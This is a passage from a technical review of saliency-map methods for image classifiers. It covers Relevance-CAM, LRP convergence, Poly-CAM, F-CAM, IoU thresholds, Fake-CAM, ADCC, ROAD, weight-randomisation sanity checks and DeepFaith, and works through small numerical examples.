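At the last layer, the choice of method hardly matters. Earlier in ResNet-50, Relevance-CAM is far better than the others, which suggests that Grad-CAM's maps are poor there partly because it weights the channels badly, rather than because the channels lack class information. But Relevance-CAM's last-layer map is much better than its finer, earlier one, and on VGG-16 its early map is also poor.

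Summing the relevance in each channel also discards where in the channel it was. The toy network has a single channel with activations (2, 1; 0, 3), and its classifier reads only the top-left cell. The score is 8, and LRP correctly assigns relevance (8, 0; 0, 0). Relevance-CAM sums this to 8 and multiplies the whole channel by 8, which gives (16, 8; 0, 24) if we leave out the contrastive start. The highest value is again in a cell the classifier ignores.

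Keeping a separate value for each cell avoids this error. One could start from the HiResCAM map of Draelos and Carin, which is exact for networks with a single linear layer after the last convolution, and propagate each cell's value down to the pixels. A conserving rule would preserve the total, but how each cell's value is divided among the pixels would depend on the rule chosen for the lower layers.

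### When every class gets the same map

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that repeating the $z^+$ rule over many layers can make the starting point irrelevant. This is a more serious problem than a questionable split at one unit.

At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. All the relevance starts at the first unit for "dog" and at the second for "cat".

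| Layers passed | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the maps for the two classes look identical, even though conservation holds throughout, with a total of exactly 1 in every row.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix maps every starting vector onto the same line. The upper layers, which distinguish between classes, can then change only the overall scale or sign of the map, and rescaling for display removes the scale. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show how close its product comes to rank one. Convolutions also slow the convergence because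 they mix only neighbouring positions.

Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both to the early layers and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified rules they tested reached at least 0.99. In a small network with six layers, the median for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same. Sixt and colleagues think this went unnoticed partly because standard benchmark photographs usually contain objects of only one class, so nobody sees that a second class would get the same map.

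(Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, since its extra ReLU means that it isn't a fixed chain of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in an earlier weight-randomisation test of it and of Guided Grad-CAM.)

### Replies, and the rules that escape

One response is composite LRP, which applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that favours positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that with this method, the upper layers of VGG-16 could change the brightness of whole areas of the map but not the details inside them. Guided Grad-CAM works in much the same way, using a coarse map that depends on the class to brighten and dim fine detail that doesn't. Composite LRP did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer and many convolutions whose filters overlap on a 7-by-7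 grid.

Another option is to subtract the map for the other classes, as contrastive LRP does. In the two-unit example, subtracting "cat" from "dog" after three layers leaves (0.008, -0.008). The signs are right, but rescaling for display would make this tiny difference look as strong as the original one, and would also amplify any numerical error of similar size. Sixt and colleagues say that contrast improves class sensitivity but does not remove the convergence. Relevance-CAM depends on the same kind of difference, but it passes through fewer layers because it stops before the image. Lee and colleagues show it separating a zebra from an elephant even at ResNet-50's first stage, so a usable difference survived in that case.

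Negative relevance allows a rule to avoid this convergence. Suppose each unit in the example passes 1.5 times its relevance straight down and -0.5 times its relevance to the other side. The total is still 1, but "dog" now goes from (1, 0) to (1.5, -0.5) and then (2.5, -1.5), while "cat" gets the same values with the positions swapped. The classes stay distinct, but the values grow with depth. Sixt and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in real networks. A rule that weighted positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 still converged, and much larger weights reduced the convergence but made the maps noisy.

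Two of the methods they tested avoided the problem completely. One was the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input. The other was DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a reference, such as a blurred copy. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. Grad-CAM and methods that average ordinary gradients don't have this problem either. Avoiding it lets the upper layers influence the map but doesn't guarantee that the map is right.

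Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute part of this account. They argue that guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule both filter out negative terms, which steers the result towards the input image at every layer. On their account, random weights don't disturb this process, which would explain why randomising the upper layers changes the maps so little, but deleting weights should disturb it. When they deleted most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers, the maps did lose much of their content.

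This shows that some changes in the upper layers do affect the maps. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, because deleting weights makes zero and orthogonal columns more likely, and the theorem excludes both. Zheng and colleagues also propose reading these maps as a picture of the input information that reaches the decision, not as a score for each pixel. That reading may be useful for studying what the network filters out, but it gives up the claim that a brighter pixel mattered more, which is how most people read a heatmap. Catalogues of the field now routinely include the failure, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failed sanity checks as the typical fault of rule-modified backpropagation.

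### Poly-CAM

Poly-CAM carries a deep map to finer layers without gradients or relevance. *VisualBackProp* (2016), a method first built for networks that steer cars, had already passed information from the last feature maps back to finer resolution by using activation values instead of gradients. Poly-CAM makes the process specific to a class. It starts with an ordinary class activation map at the last layer and repeats one step for each finer layer:

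$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(M_l) \odot U(P_{l+1})$$

$P_{l+1}$ is the map built so far, $U$ enlarges it to the next grid, and $M_l$ is the class activation map of the finer layer. LNorm splits $M_l$ into blocks, one for each cell of the coarser grid, and divides each value by the mean of its block.

Suppose two neighbouring cells of the deep map have values of 6 and 2, and each covers a two-by-two block of the finer layer. The activations in the two blocks are (4, 0; 0, 0) and (100, 100; 0, 0), with means of 1 and 50. LNorm divides each block by its mean, giving (4, 0; 0, 0) and (2, 2; 0, 0). Multiplying by the deep values gives (24, 0; 0, 0) and (4, 4; 0, 0), whose means are 6 and 2, as in the deep map. With bilinear enlargement, this match is only approximate. Without LNorm, the second block would peak at 200 and the first at only 24. When *Poly-CAM* tested the method without LNorm, the maps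 highlighted only a few high-contrast details, such as eyes and beaks.

LNorm preserves the importance that the deep map assigns to each block. The finer layer determines how that importance is distributed within the block, and early layers respond to edges of all kinds.

The weights for the channels in $M_l$ come from masking. The main version of the method computes each weight from the sum of two values, the class probability when only the area highlighted by the channel is visible and the drop in probability when that area is hidden. The 2024 journal version of *Poly-CAM* adds a method that needs less computation and works by switching groups of similar channels on and off inside the network.

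The following results are for 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Map | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM, fused | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Zoom-CAM, fused | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Poly-CAM's starting map, last layer | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poly-CAM, all five layers | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
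| Earliest layer on its own, same weights | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Refinement clearly beats taking a map from an early layer alone and doesn't damage the deep map, but its gains over the deep map are small. On VGG-16 the grid grows from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224, or 256 times as many values, while insertion rises by 0.01 and deletion improves by 0.03. Zoom-CAM scores about the same on VGG-16. Refinement also makes the map somewhat less stable on ResNet-50, where the maximum sensitivity to small changes in the image was 0.066 for Poly-CAM and 0.021 for Grad-CAM.

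The improvement is much more obvious to the eye. Poly-CAM picks out the spots of a spotted salamander and the threads of a spider's web, and the 2022 paper calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing such maps. The results on guided backpropagation make that standard hard to accept, because a map that copies edges from the image will look precise whether or not the network relied on those edges.

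### Random fields and random walks

If the fine detail comes largely from the photograph anyway, one can take it from there directly. Conditional random fields do this by putting a price on boundaries. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021), in *F-CAM*, use the following penalty:

$$\mathcal{R}(S, X) = \sum_{t} (S^t)^{\top} W\,(1 - S^t)$$

$X$ is the photograph, and $S^t$ holds every pixel's probability of belonging to region $t$, which is either the foreground or the background. The matrix $W$ contains an affinity for each pair of pixels, which is high if the pixels are close together and similar in colour.

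If two pixels have an affinity of 0.9, and one is fully foreground and the other fully background, each region adds 0.9 to the penalty, for a total of 1.8. With an affinity of 0.1, the total would be 0.2. Putting both pixels in the same region adds no penalty. A boundary therefore adds the least penalty along a change of colour. Another term has to tie the result to the original heatmap, since a map with every pixel in the foreground has no boundaries and no penalty.

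Random walks instead spread heatmap values from each pixel to similar ones. People who use heatmaps to make segmentation labels often train a second network to predict these similarities, called affinities, so that two differently coloured parts of one object can still count as similar.

1. Compute the affinity between each pixel and its neighbours, and give each pixel an affinity of 1 with itself.
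2. Divide each pixel's affinities by their sum, so that they add up to one. They now work as the probabilities of a walker's next step.
3. Replace each pixel's heat with the average heat at the places the walker might go, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose three pixels in a row show a dog's head, its back and the grass, and the heatmap is (1, 0, 0). The head and back have an affinity of 0.9, the back and grass 0.1, and the head and grass 0. The back's affinities with the three pixels are 0.9, 1 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum, 2, gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. Its new heat is 0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.45. The head's affinities are 1, 0.9 and 0, so its new heat is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The grass stays at 0. After one update the map is about (0.53, 0.45, 0), and after a second it is about (0.49, 0.46, 0.04). The heat has spread across the dog, and little of it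 has reached the grass.

If the classifier uses only the head, the correct map is (1, 0, 0), up to scale, and the walk has moved nearly half of the heat to a pixel that cannot affect the score. If the dog then wears a green coat, so that its back resembles the grass and the two affinities are swapped, one update gives (0.91, 0.05, 0). The class score, its gradients and the original heatmap do not change, because the classifier does not use the back. The edge of the refined map moves only because the colours changed.

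A learned affinity might make fewer errors on the coat, but it comes from the second network and so adds no information about the first. Preserving the total heat doesn't help either. Even if the probabilities were set so that each pixel passed on exactly the heat it had, the back would still receive heat that belongs to the head.

### Learned upscaling with F-CAM

F-CAM replaces upsampling with a decoder, a second network that turns the classifier's features into a full-size map. Belharbi and colleagues first train the classifier and then freeze it, so training the decoder can't change its decisions. The decoder's training labels come from the coarse heatmap. Pixels above an automatically chosen threshold are labelled foreground, and a fixed share of pixels, those with the lowest values, is labelled background. Many of these labels are wrong, so each training step uses only one random pixel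 from each group, which keeps the decoder from copying the heatmap exactly. The random-field penalty encourages the map's edges to follow changes of colour, and a size term encourages both regions to be as large as the other terms allow.

The tests of the method used CUB, a set of bird photographs, and OpenImages. The CUB score is the share of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 50% with the annotated box. The OpenImages score is the area under a precision–recall curve for pixels. Both scores are given in percent and averaged over three networks.

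| Map | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| CAM with ordinary upsampling | 63.9 | 57.5 |
| Decoder, labels from the heatmap only | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| Decoder, labels and size term | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Decoder, labels and random field | 83.2 | 67.3 |
| Decoder, all three | 86.5 | 70.6 |

Most of these very large gains appear before the random field is added. The decoder apparently learns what the objects generally look like from thousands of noisy heatmaps. CAM's starting score on CUB was low, given that a blob placed in the middle of every image scores 59.7. Belharbi and colleagues also chose the best model and some settings using annotated validation images, so the method still depends partly on human outlines.

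Localisation on CUB improved by 22.6 points with the classifier frozen, so its weights, scores and reasons for its decisions stayed the same. The decoder uses the classifier's features, but it is trained to match the labels, the colours and the size constraint, and nothing checks whether a pixel it adds affects the class score. Its foreground map also isn't tied to a class, so it can't show why the network classified the image as one bird rather than another. Belharbi and colleagues measured localisation and classification, not faithfulness. They also show cases in which the original heatmap missed the object and the decoder learned to draw clean edges around the wrong thing.

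### Segmentation models, and what a mask can explain

Recent methods take their edges from large pretrained models. Eshghi and colleagues describe some that use masks from SAM (the Segment Anything Model), which outlines objects regardless of class, and others that use affinities from DINO, a model trained on images without labels. They identify "mixed-source evidence" and biases inherited from the pretrained model as recurring gaps in this family.

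Suppose a segmentation mask covers a dog with 100 pixels, and the heatmap has a value of 1 on the 20 pixels of its head and 0 on the rest. A simple refinement gives every pixel in the mask the average heat inside it, which is 0.2. Rescaling for display turns this into 1, and the whole dog lights up with a perfect outline. The heatmap only determined which mask to fill, and everything else came from the segmentation model, so the final picture doesn't show that the classifier relied on the head.

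Fitting a heatmap to image edges is appropriate when the aim is a segmentation mask. Someone cutting dogs out of photographs wants the whole dog, and a change of colour is good evidence of where the dog ends. The classifier's heatmap only has to show roughly where the dog is, and agreement with human outlines is the right test of the mask.

That test is not enough when the mask is offered as an explanation, because a refinement can score better by adding parts of the object that the network ignored. The added pixels also have to affect the classifier. One can check this by hiding the part of the dog that the refinement added, leaving the original hot region visible, and seeing whether the class score falls. Publishing the unrefined map next to the refined one also lets readers tell the classifier's evidence from the edges supplied by the photograph or by a second model.

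For the network that distinguished doctors from nurses by their faces and hair, a segmentation model would probably have extended the highlighted region from the hair to the whole person, including the uniform and stethoscope. The network would then have appeared to use the right features.

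## What localisation and faithfulness scores establish

Extending that map from the hair to the whole person would probably also have raised its localisation score. Researchers usually recommend a refinement because it raises scores like this one, so the recommendation is only as reliable as the scores.

### When the evidence lies outside the object

A classifier can get much of its evidence from an object's surroundings. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Opti-CAM* by running VGG-16 on two altered copies of ImageNet photographs. The class probability fell by an average of 67.2% when the copy kept only the area inside a human-drawn box around the object, but by 44.0% when it kept only the area outside. The comparison is rough, because the two copies show different amounts of the photograph and both contain large blank areas, but it is evidence against the idea that a good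 map must stay inside the box.

They then cut each heatmap down to the part inside the box, which put all of its energy on the annotated region. Multiplying the image by the whole Grad-CAM map lowered the class probability by 15.0% on average, while multiplying it by the cut map lowered it by 72.6%. The cut improved localisation but removed much of the information the prediction depended on.

A low localisation score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier uses context and the map correctly shows this. A high score is also ambiguous, because a map that highlights the centre of every image will score well on photographs with a central subject. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest using poor localisation across a validation set to detect a classifier that gets its right answers from context. This requires separate evidence that the maps are faithful.

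### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

The threshold used to compute IoU can determine which map scores higher. On a strip of nine cells, a sharp map might have the values (0, 0, 0, 0.4, 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and a broad map (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0). A small object covers the middle three cells and a large one the middle seven.

| Object | Threshold | IoU, sharp map | IoU, broad map |
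|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Small | 0.7 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Large | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

For the small object, raising the threshold reverses the ranking. At a threshold of 0.3, so does changing the size of the object.

The same thing happens on the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used. They compared ten maps at three thresholds, expressed as fractions of each map's maximum.

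| Map | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 16.3% | 15.4% | 7.3% |
| HiResCAM | 12.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 8.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| LayerCAM | 8.0% | 14.7% | 15.9% |

At 0.3, the fused map ranks first of the ten and LayerCAM eighth. At 0.7, LayerCAM ranks first and the fused map eighth, although the maps, scans and tumour outlines are the same. On photographs, object size also changed the ranking, with broad maps ahead on the full set and the fused map ahead on small objects.

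Rescaling a saliency map can have the same effect as changing the threshold. For example, raising every value to the power 1/8 brightens the weak areas without changing the order of the pixels. Thresholding the new map at 0.5 then selects the same region as thresholding the original at $0.5^8$, or about 0.004. Two papers that rescale their maps differently may therefore report different IoUs for the same method, even if they use the same threshold.

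### Average drop, average increase and Fake-CAM

Average drop is paired with average increase, the share of images for which multiplying the image by its heatmap raises the class probability. Neither measure penalises a map for covering the whole image.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem using a map called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. The map contains no information about the network. On VGG-16 and the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.51%, compared with 66.42% and 5.92% for Grad-CAM.

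The drop is low because the masked image is almost the original. The increase is high because it measures how often the probability rises, not by how much. Blanking a corner slightly raises the probability for nearly half of the images, and a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.9. Zhang, Torres and colleagues call this a fundamental flaw in the two metrics and propose a third, average gain, which accounts for the size of the rise. The table gives their results for ResNet-50.

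| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Average gain (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 |

Average gain does expose Fake-CAM. But Opti-CAM's lead is weak evidence, because it picks each image's channel weights to maximise the class score of the masked image, which is nearly what all three columns measure. On ResNet-50 it did worse than Grad-CAM at insertion (62.0 against 66.3) and deletion (19.7 against 14.7). It also put more of its map in VGG-16's dead zone than Grad-CAM did. Zhang, Torres and colleagues respond that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps.

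Fake-CAM also scores well on localisation. With ResNet-50, it scored 99.8% in the pointing game, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. Nearly every pixel in its map ties for the highest value, and the scoring software probably counts a hit if any tied pixel lies inside the object. Its localisation error was 54.0%, lower than all eight real methods in the comparison, presumably because a box around almost the whole image overlaps a large object enough to count as correct.

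Poppi and colleagues proposed a composite score, ADCC, that should catch such maps. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map that the same method makes for the masked image. Complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

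Domeniconi and colleagues gamed ADCC with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. If the network still recognises the image at half brightness, the average drop is near 0 and ADCC is about 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75. Poppi and colleagues measured an ADCC of 0.753 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

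These results weaken the case for refinements that mainly improve average drop. For example, ADAPT-CAM more than halved the average drop of Grad-CAM++ on DenseNet121 but hardly changed the insertion score.

### Insertion, deletion and unfamiliar images

Insertion and deletion scores depend on how the map ranks the pixels, so a nearly constant map gains no automatic advantage. Their weakness is that they test the network on images unlike anything in its training data. Halfway through a deletion test, the input may be a dog with a flat grey area where its head was, or a lawn covered in grey dots. The class score can fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is unfamiliar, and the area under the curve combines the two effects.

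SVD-Fusion CAM shows how much the choice between the tests can matter. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran both on 180 brain scans and 180 photographs.

| Map | Scans, insertion (higher is better) | Scans, deletion (lower is better) | Photographs, insertion | Photographs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 0.8471 | 0.5104 | 0.8477 | 0.3488 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, single layer | 0.8446 | 0.4534 | 0.8378 | 0.3534 |
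| HiResCAM | 0.8398 | 0.4417 | 0.8541 | 0.3412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.8225 | 0.4652 | 0.8369 | 0.3613 |

On the scans, the fused map localised much better than HiResCAM, scoring 43.3% against 25.4% in the pointing game, but it showed no dependable gain in faithfulness. It had the best insertion score of the ten maps tested, but its lead over HiResCAM (p = 0.04) was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On deletion, it ranked seventh and did clearly worse than its own single-layer version. On photographs, HiResCAM had the best mean on both insertion and deletion.

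Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the test for the poor deletion score. They argue that when a map is finely structured, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. This may not hold in general, since Srinivas and Fleuret found that scattered black pixels disrupt a network's output by themselves. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also argue that scans with missing tissue are very different from the network's training data. This is reasonable, but it also applies to insertion on the same scans, where the fused map did well.

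### Why a random order belongs in every table

An insertion score, however high, means little without the score for restoring pixels in random order. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs. The two methods had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 for random order.

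The deletion scores were 0.356 and 0.340 for the two methods and 0.225 for random order. Lower is better, so removing random pixels weakened the prediction faster than removing the pixels the maps ranked highest. Mandal and colleagues think this is because a leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so plenty of evidence remains after the highest-ranked region is removed.

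Their robustness tests suggest another reason. The network kept more than 90% accuracy through four of five levels of blur, but the strongest noise reduced its accuracy to 20%. Insertion starts from a blurred image, which this network can probably still classify, so any order of pixels scores well. Random deletion scatters altered pixels over the leaf, much as noise does, while deletion guided by a heatmap removes a solid patch, which looks more like local blur. The scores may depend as much on the network's tolerance of different kinds of damage as on the maps.

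In a similar study of sign language, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), Grad-CAM maps scored much better than a random-order control. Their insertion score was 0.888, compared with 0.605 for random order, and their deletion score was 0.081, compared with 0.211. A signing hand takes up a small part of the picture, so there is more to gain from finding it.

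This study also has a clear case in which a sharper map scored worse. The Grad-CAM++ maps fit tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little beyond. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.774 on insertion and 0.110 on deletion, both worse than Grad-CAM. When the network was given only the highlighted area, the class probability fell by 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM. Average drop favours broad maps, so that result alone is weak evidence. But Grad-CAM also scored better on insertion and deletion, even though those tests may favour compact maps.

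Controls are also needed because scores from different papers are hardly comparable. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Poppi and colleagues report insertion scores of 19.56 for Grad-CAM and 35.70 for Fake-CAM, an uninformative map. In a later study, Zhang, Torres and colleagues report 64.1 for Grad-CAM and 46.1 for Fake-CAM. Grad-CAM therefore did worse than an uninformative map in the first study and much better in the second.

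### Scores tested against a known answer

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", tries to reduce the artefacts of deletion by filling each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. Its score is the class probability after removing the lowest-ranked pixels minus the probability after removing the highest-ranked ones, averaged over several fractions of the image. A random order should score about zero, so the score has a built-in comparison with chance. Because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, its score stayed at 0.71 when Domeniconi and colleagues raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which makes the map look far more diffuse. Their ARCC score, which replaces average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

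To find out which scores are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset where the correct saliency map is nearly known. Each image has a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, so the background can't help the classifier. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then made maps with ten methods and checked how closely each score tracked the similarity between the maps and the true shapes.

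Average drop tracked it worst and ARCC best. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equal and average drop was last again. The result for average drop fits what else is known about it. ARCC's lead needs more caution, because its designers also designed one of the two tests. A network might also recognise a triangle from a single corner, in which case a map of the whole triangle would not be correct.

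### Randomising the weights

The weight-randomisation test requires neither annotations nor damaged images. Adebayo and colleagues motivate it with a linear function, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation, as they should. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

Many methods did badly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's parameters. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), of the tested methods, only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM fully passed both checks. The same paper notes that the similarity measures sometimes registered a change where the maps looked almost identical, so whether a method passes can depend on the measure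 used.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied the test to 60 brain scans, with five random draws of the weights. The table shows the rank correlation between the original map and the map produced after randomising only the classifier head, which turns the final features into class scores.

| Map | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
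| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 0.280 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Randomising the head doesn't change an Eigen-CAM map, because Eigen-CAM uses only the activations of a convolutional layer that comes before the head. LayerCAM uses gradients but keeps only the positive ones. With random weights, about half of the gradients are positive, and these are spread over many channels, so the weighted sum is probably close to a plain sum of the channels whatever the weights are. If the trained map is also close to that sum, randomising the head will hardly change the map.

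LayerCAM also had the best pointing-game score on these scans (30.7%) of the methods compared with SVD-Fusion CAM. It found tumours fairly well, even though its map barely depended on how the network distinguished diagnoses. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that such maps largely reflect the structure of the image. That goes a little too far, because randomising the head leaves the trained weights of the convolutional layers in place and mainly tests whether a map depends on the class. When the team also randomised layers further down, LayerCAM's correlation fell to about 0.55. At the deeper stages, most of the gradient-based methods differed by less than the variation between random draws, so the test could not rank them.

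*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects to the test itself, showing that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object, so the method appears to fail. The paper therefore builds images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlight whichever object determines the label and look different from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation passes, as does the plain gradient. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomises the network from the top down.

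A correct map can fail the test. Grad-CAM's map is exactly right for the small network whose classifier averages the four cells of one channel, with activations (2, 1; 0, 3). Replacing the classifier's weight with any other positive number multiplies every value in the map by the same factor, so the map stays the same after rescaling. It should stay the same, because the new network uses the four cells in the same proportions.

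Failing the test can be a strong reason to suspect that a map ignores the network, but passing it doesn't confirm that the map describes the network correctly. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass easily, because the correlation between its maps would be near zero. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo's checks and still highlighted a part of the image that the modified VGG-16 could not use.

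### What DeepFaith proves

If each score has its own blind spot, one might look for a map that does best on many scores at once. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof about ten scores. Four of them compare the map's values with the effects of removing parts of the input. Removing parts whose values have a large sum should change the output a lot. The other six, which include insertion and deletion, use only the map's ranking of the parts.

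The first result is that if there is a map whose sums correlate as well as possible with the effects of removal, for every input and every collection of removed parts, then that map is optimal on the first four scores. The second result is that ranking the parts by this map is optimal on the other six. This is because a larger sum always goes with an effect at least as large, so removing the top-ranked parts first does the most damage possible at every step.

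The proposition assumes that an optimal explanation exists, although Guo and colleagues describe it as establishing this, and for some networks none exists. Suppose a collar adds 0.3 to the score for "dog", and seeing at least one eye adds 0.6. Removing the collar lowers the score by 0.3 and removing one eye doesn't change it, so the collar needs a higher value than either eye. But removing both eyes lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the collar and one eye lowers it by only 0.3. Two eyes must therefore have a higher total than the collar and one eye, so the other eye needs a higher value than the collar. No map with one number per part can meet both requirements.

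An optimal map, where one exists, is optimal only by these ten scores. All ten work by removing or restoring parts of the input, so a network's odd outputs on damaged images would also affect which map is optimal.

Guo and colleagues use an approximate method. They train a second network to imitate the best-scoring maps from existing methods and then to improve the correlation directly. This method had the best average rank, or tied for it, on all 12 tasks they tried, which covered images, text and tables. Its average ranks ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, where 1 would mean coming first on all ten scores. For one transformer on ImageNet, one of the correlations was just 0.026 out of 1.

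Once trained, this second network makes its maps without using the classifier, so randomising the classifier's weights would not change the maps until the second network was retrained.

### Whether sharper maps help people

For the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with online workers. In the first, 43 workers saw visualisations, each made for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph, and had to say which kind. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. In the second, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both had classified correctly, and used a scale from -2 to 2 to rate which network seemed more reliable. The average rating in favour of VGG-16 was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

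Both kinds of picture are equally sharp, so the improvement came from the class information in the coarse heatmap. Neither study asked people to predict a network's output for a new image, or to find and correct one of its errors.

*Feature CAM* (2024) adds fine detail from the image to Grad-CAM maps to make them easier for people to interpret. It assesses interpretability with a qualitative study, and separately measures the classifier's confidence on the pixels that the map keeps. A map can be easier to interpret without giving people a more accurate idea of the network. In a study by Draelos and Carin, for example, online workers judged Grad-CAM to be focused on the named object more often than HiResCAM, although HiResCAM was the exact explanation.

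Domeniconi and colleagues describe how users can misjudge a saliency map. Suppose every X-ray with a tumour in the training set also has a small cross at the bottom, and the network has learned to rely on the cross. A map that highlights the cross is correct, but a user who expects to see the tumour will call it bad. A more useful study would give people coarse maps, refined maps or no maps, ask them to predict the network's output for a tumour without a cross and for a healthy scan with one, and check their predictions against the actual outputs.

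## Stability certificates, impossibility theorems and verified explanations

A test on a set of images can't rule out that a map would change completely on an image that looks identical to one in the set. Some properties of some maps can be proved for every such image, and other combinations of properties are provably impossible to achieve together.

### Maps that change while predictions stay the same

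Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that changes too small to see could move a photograph's saliency map to other parts of the picture without changing the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not Grad-CAM.

Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network can jump at the border between two linear pieces even though the score doesn't. Suppose a score is 3 times the larger of two pixel values. For the image (0.51, 0.50) the gradient is (3, 0), and for (0.50, 0.51) it is (0, 3). The score is 1.53 both times, but all the importance has moved from one pixel to the other.

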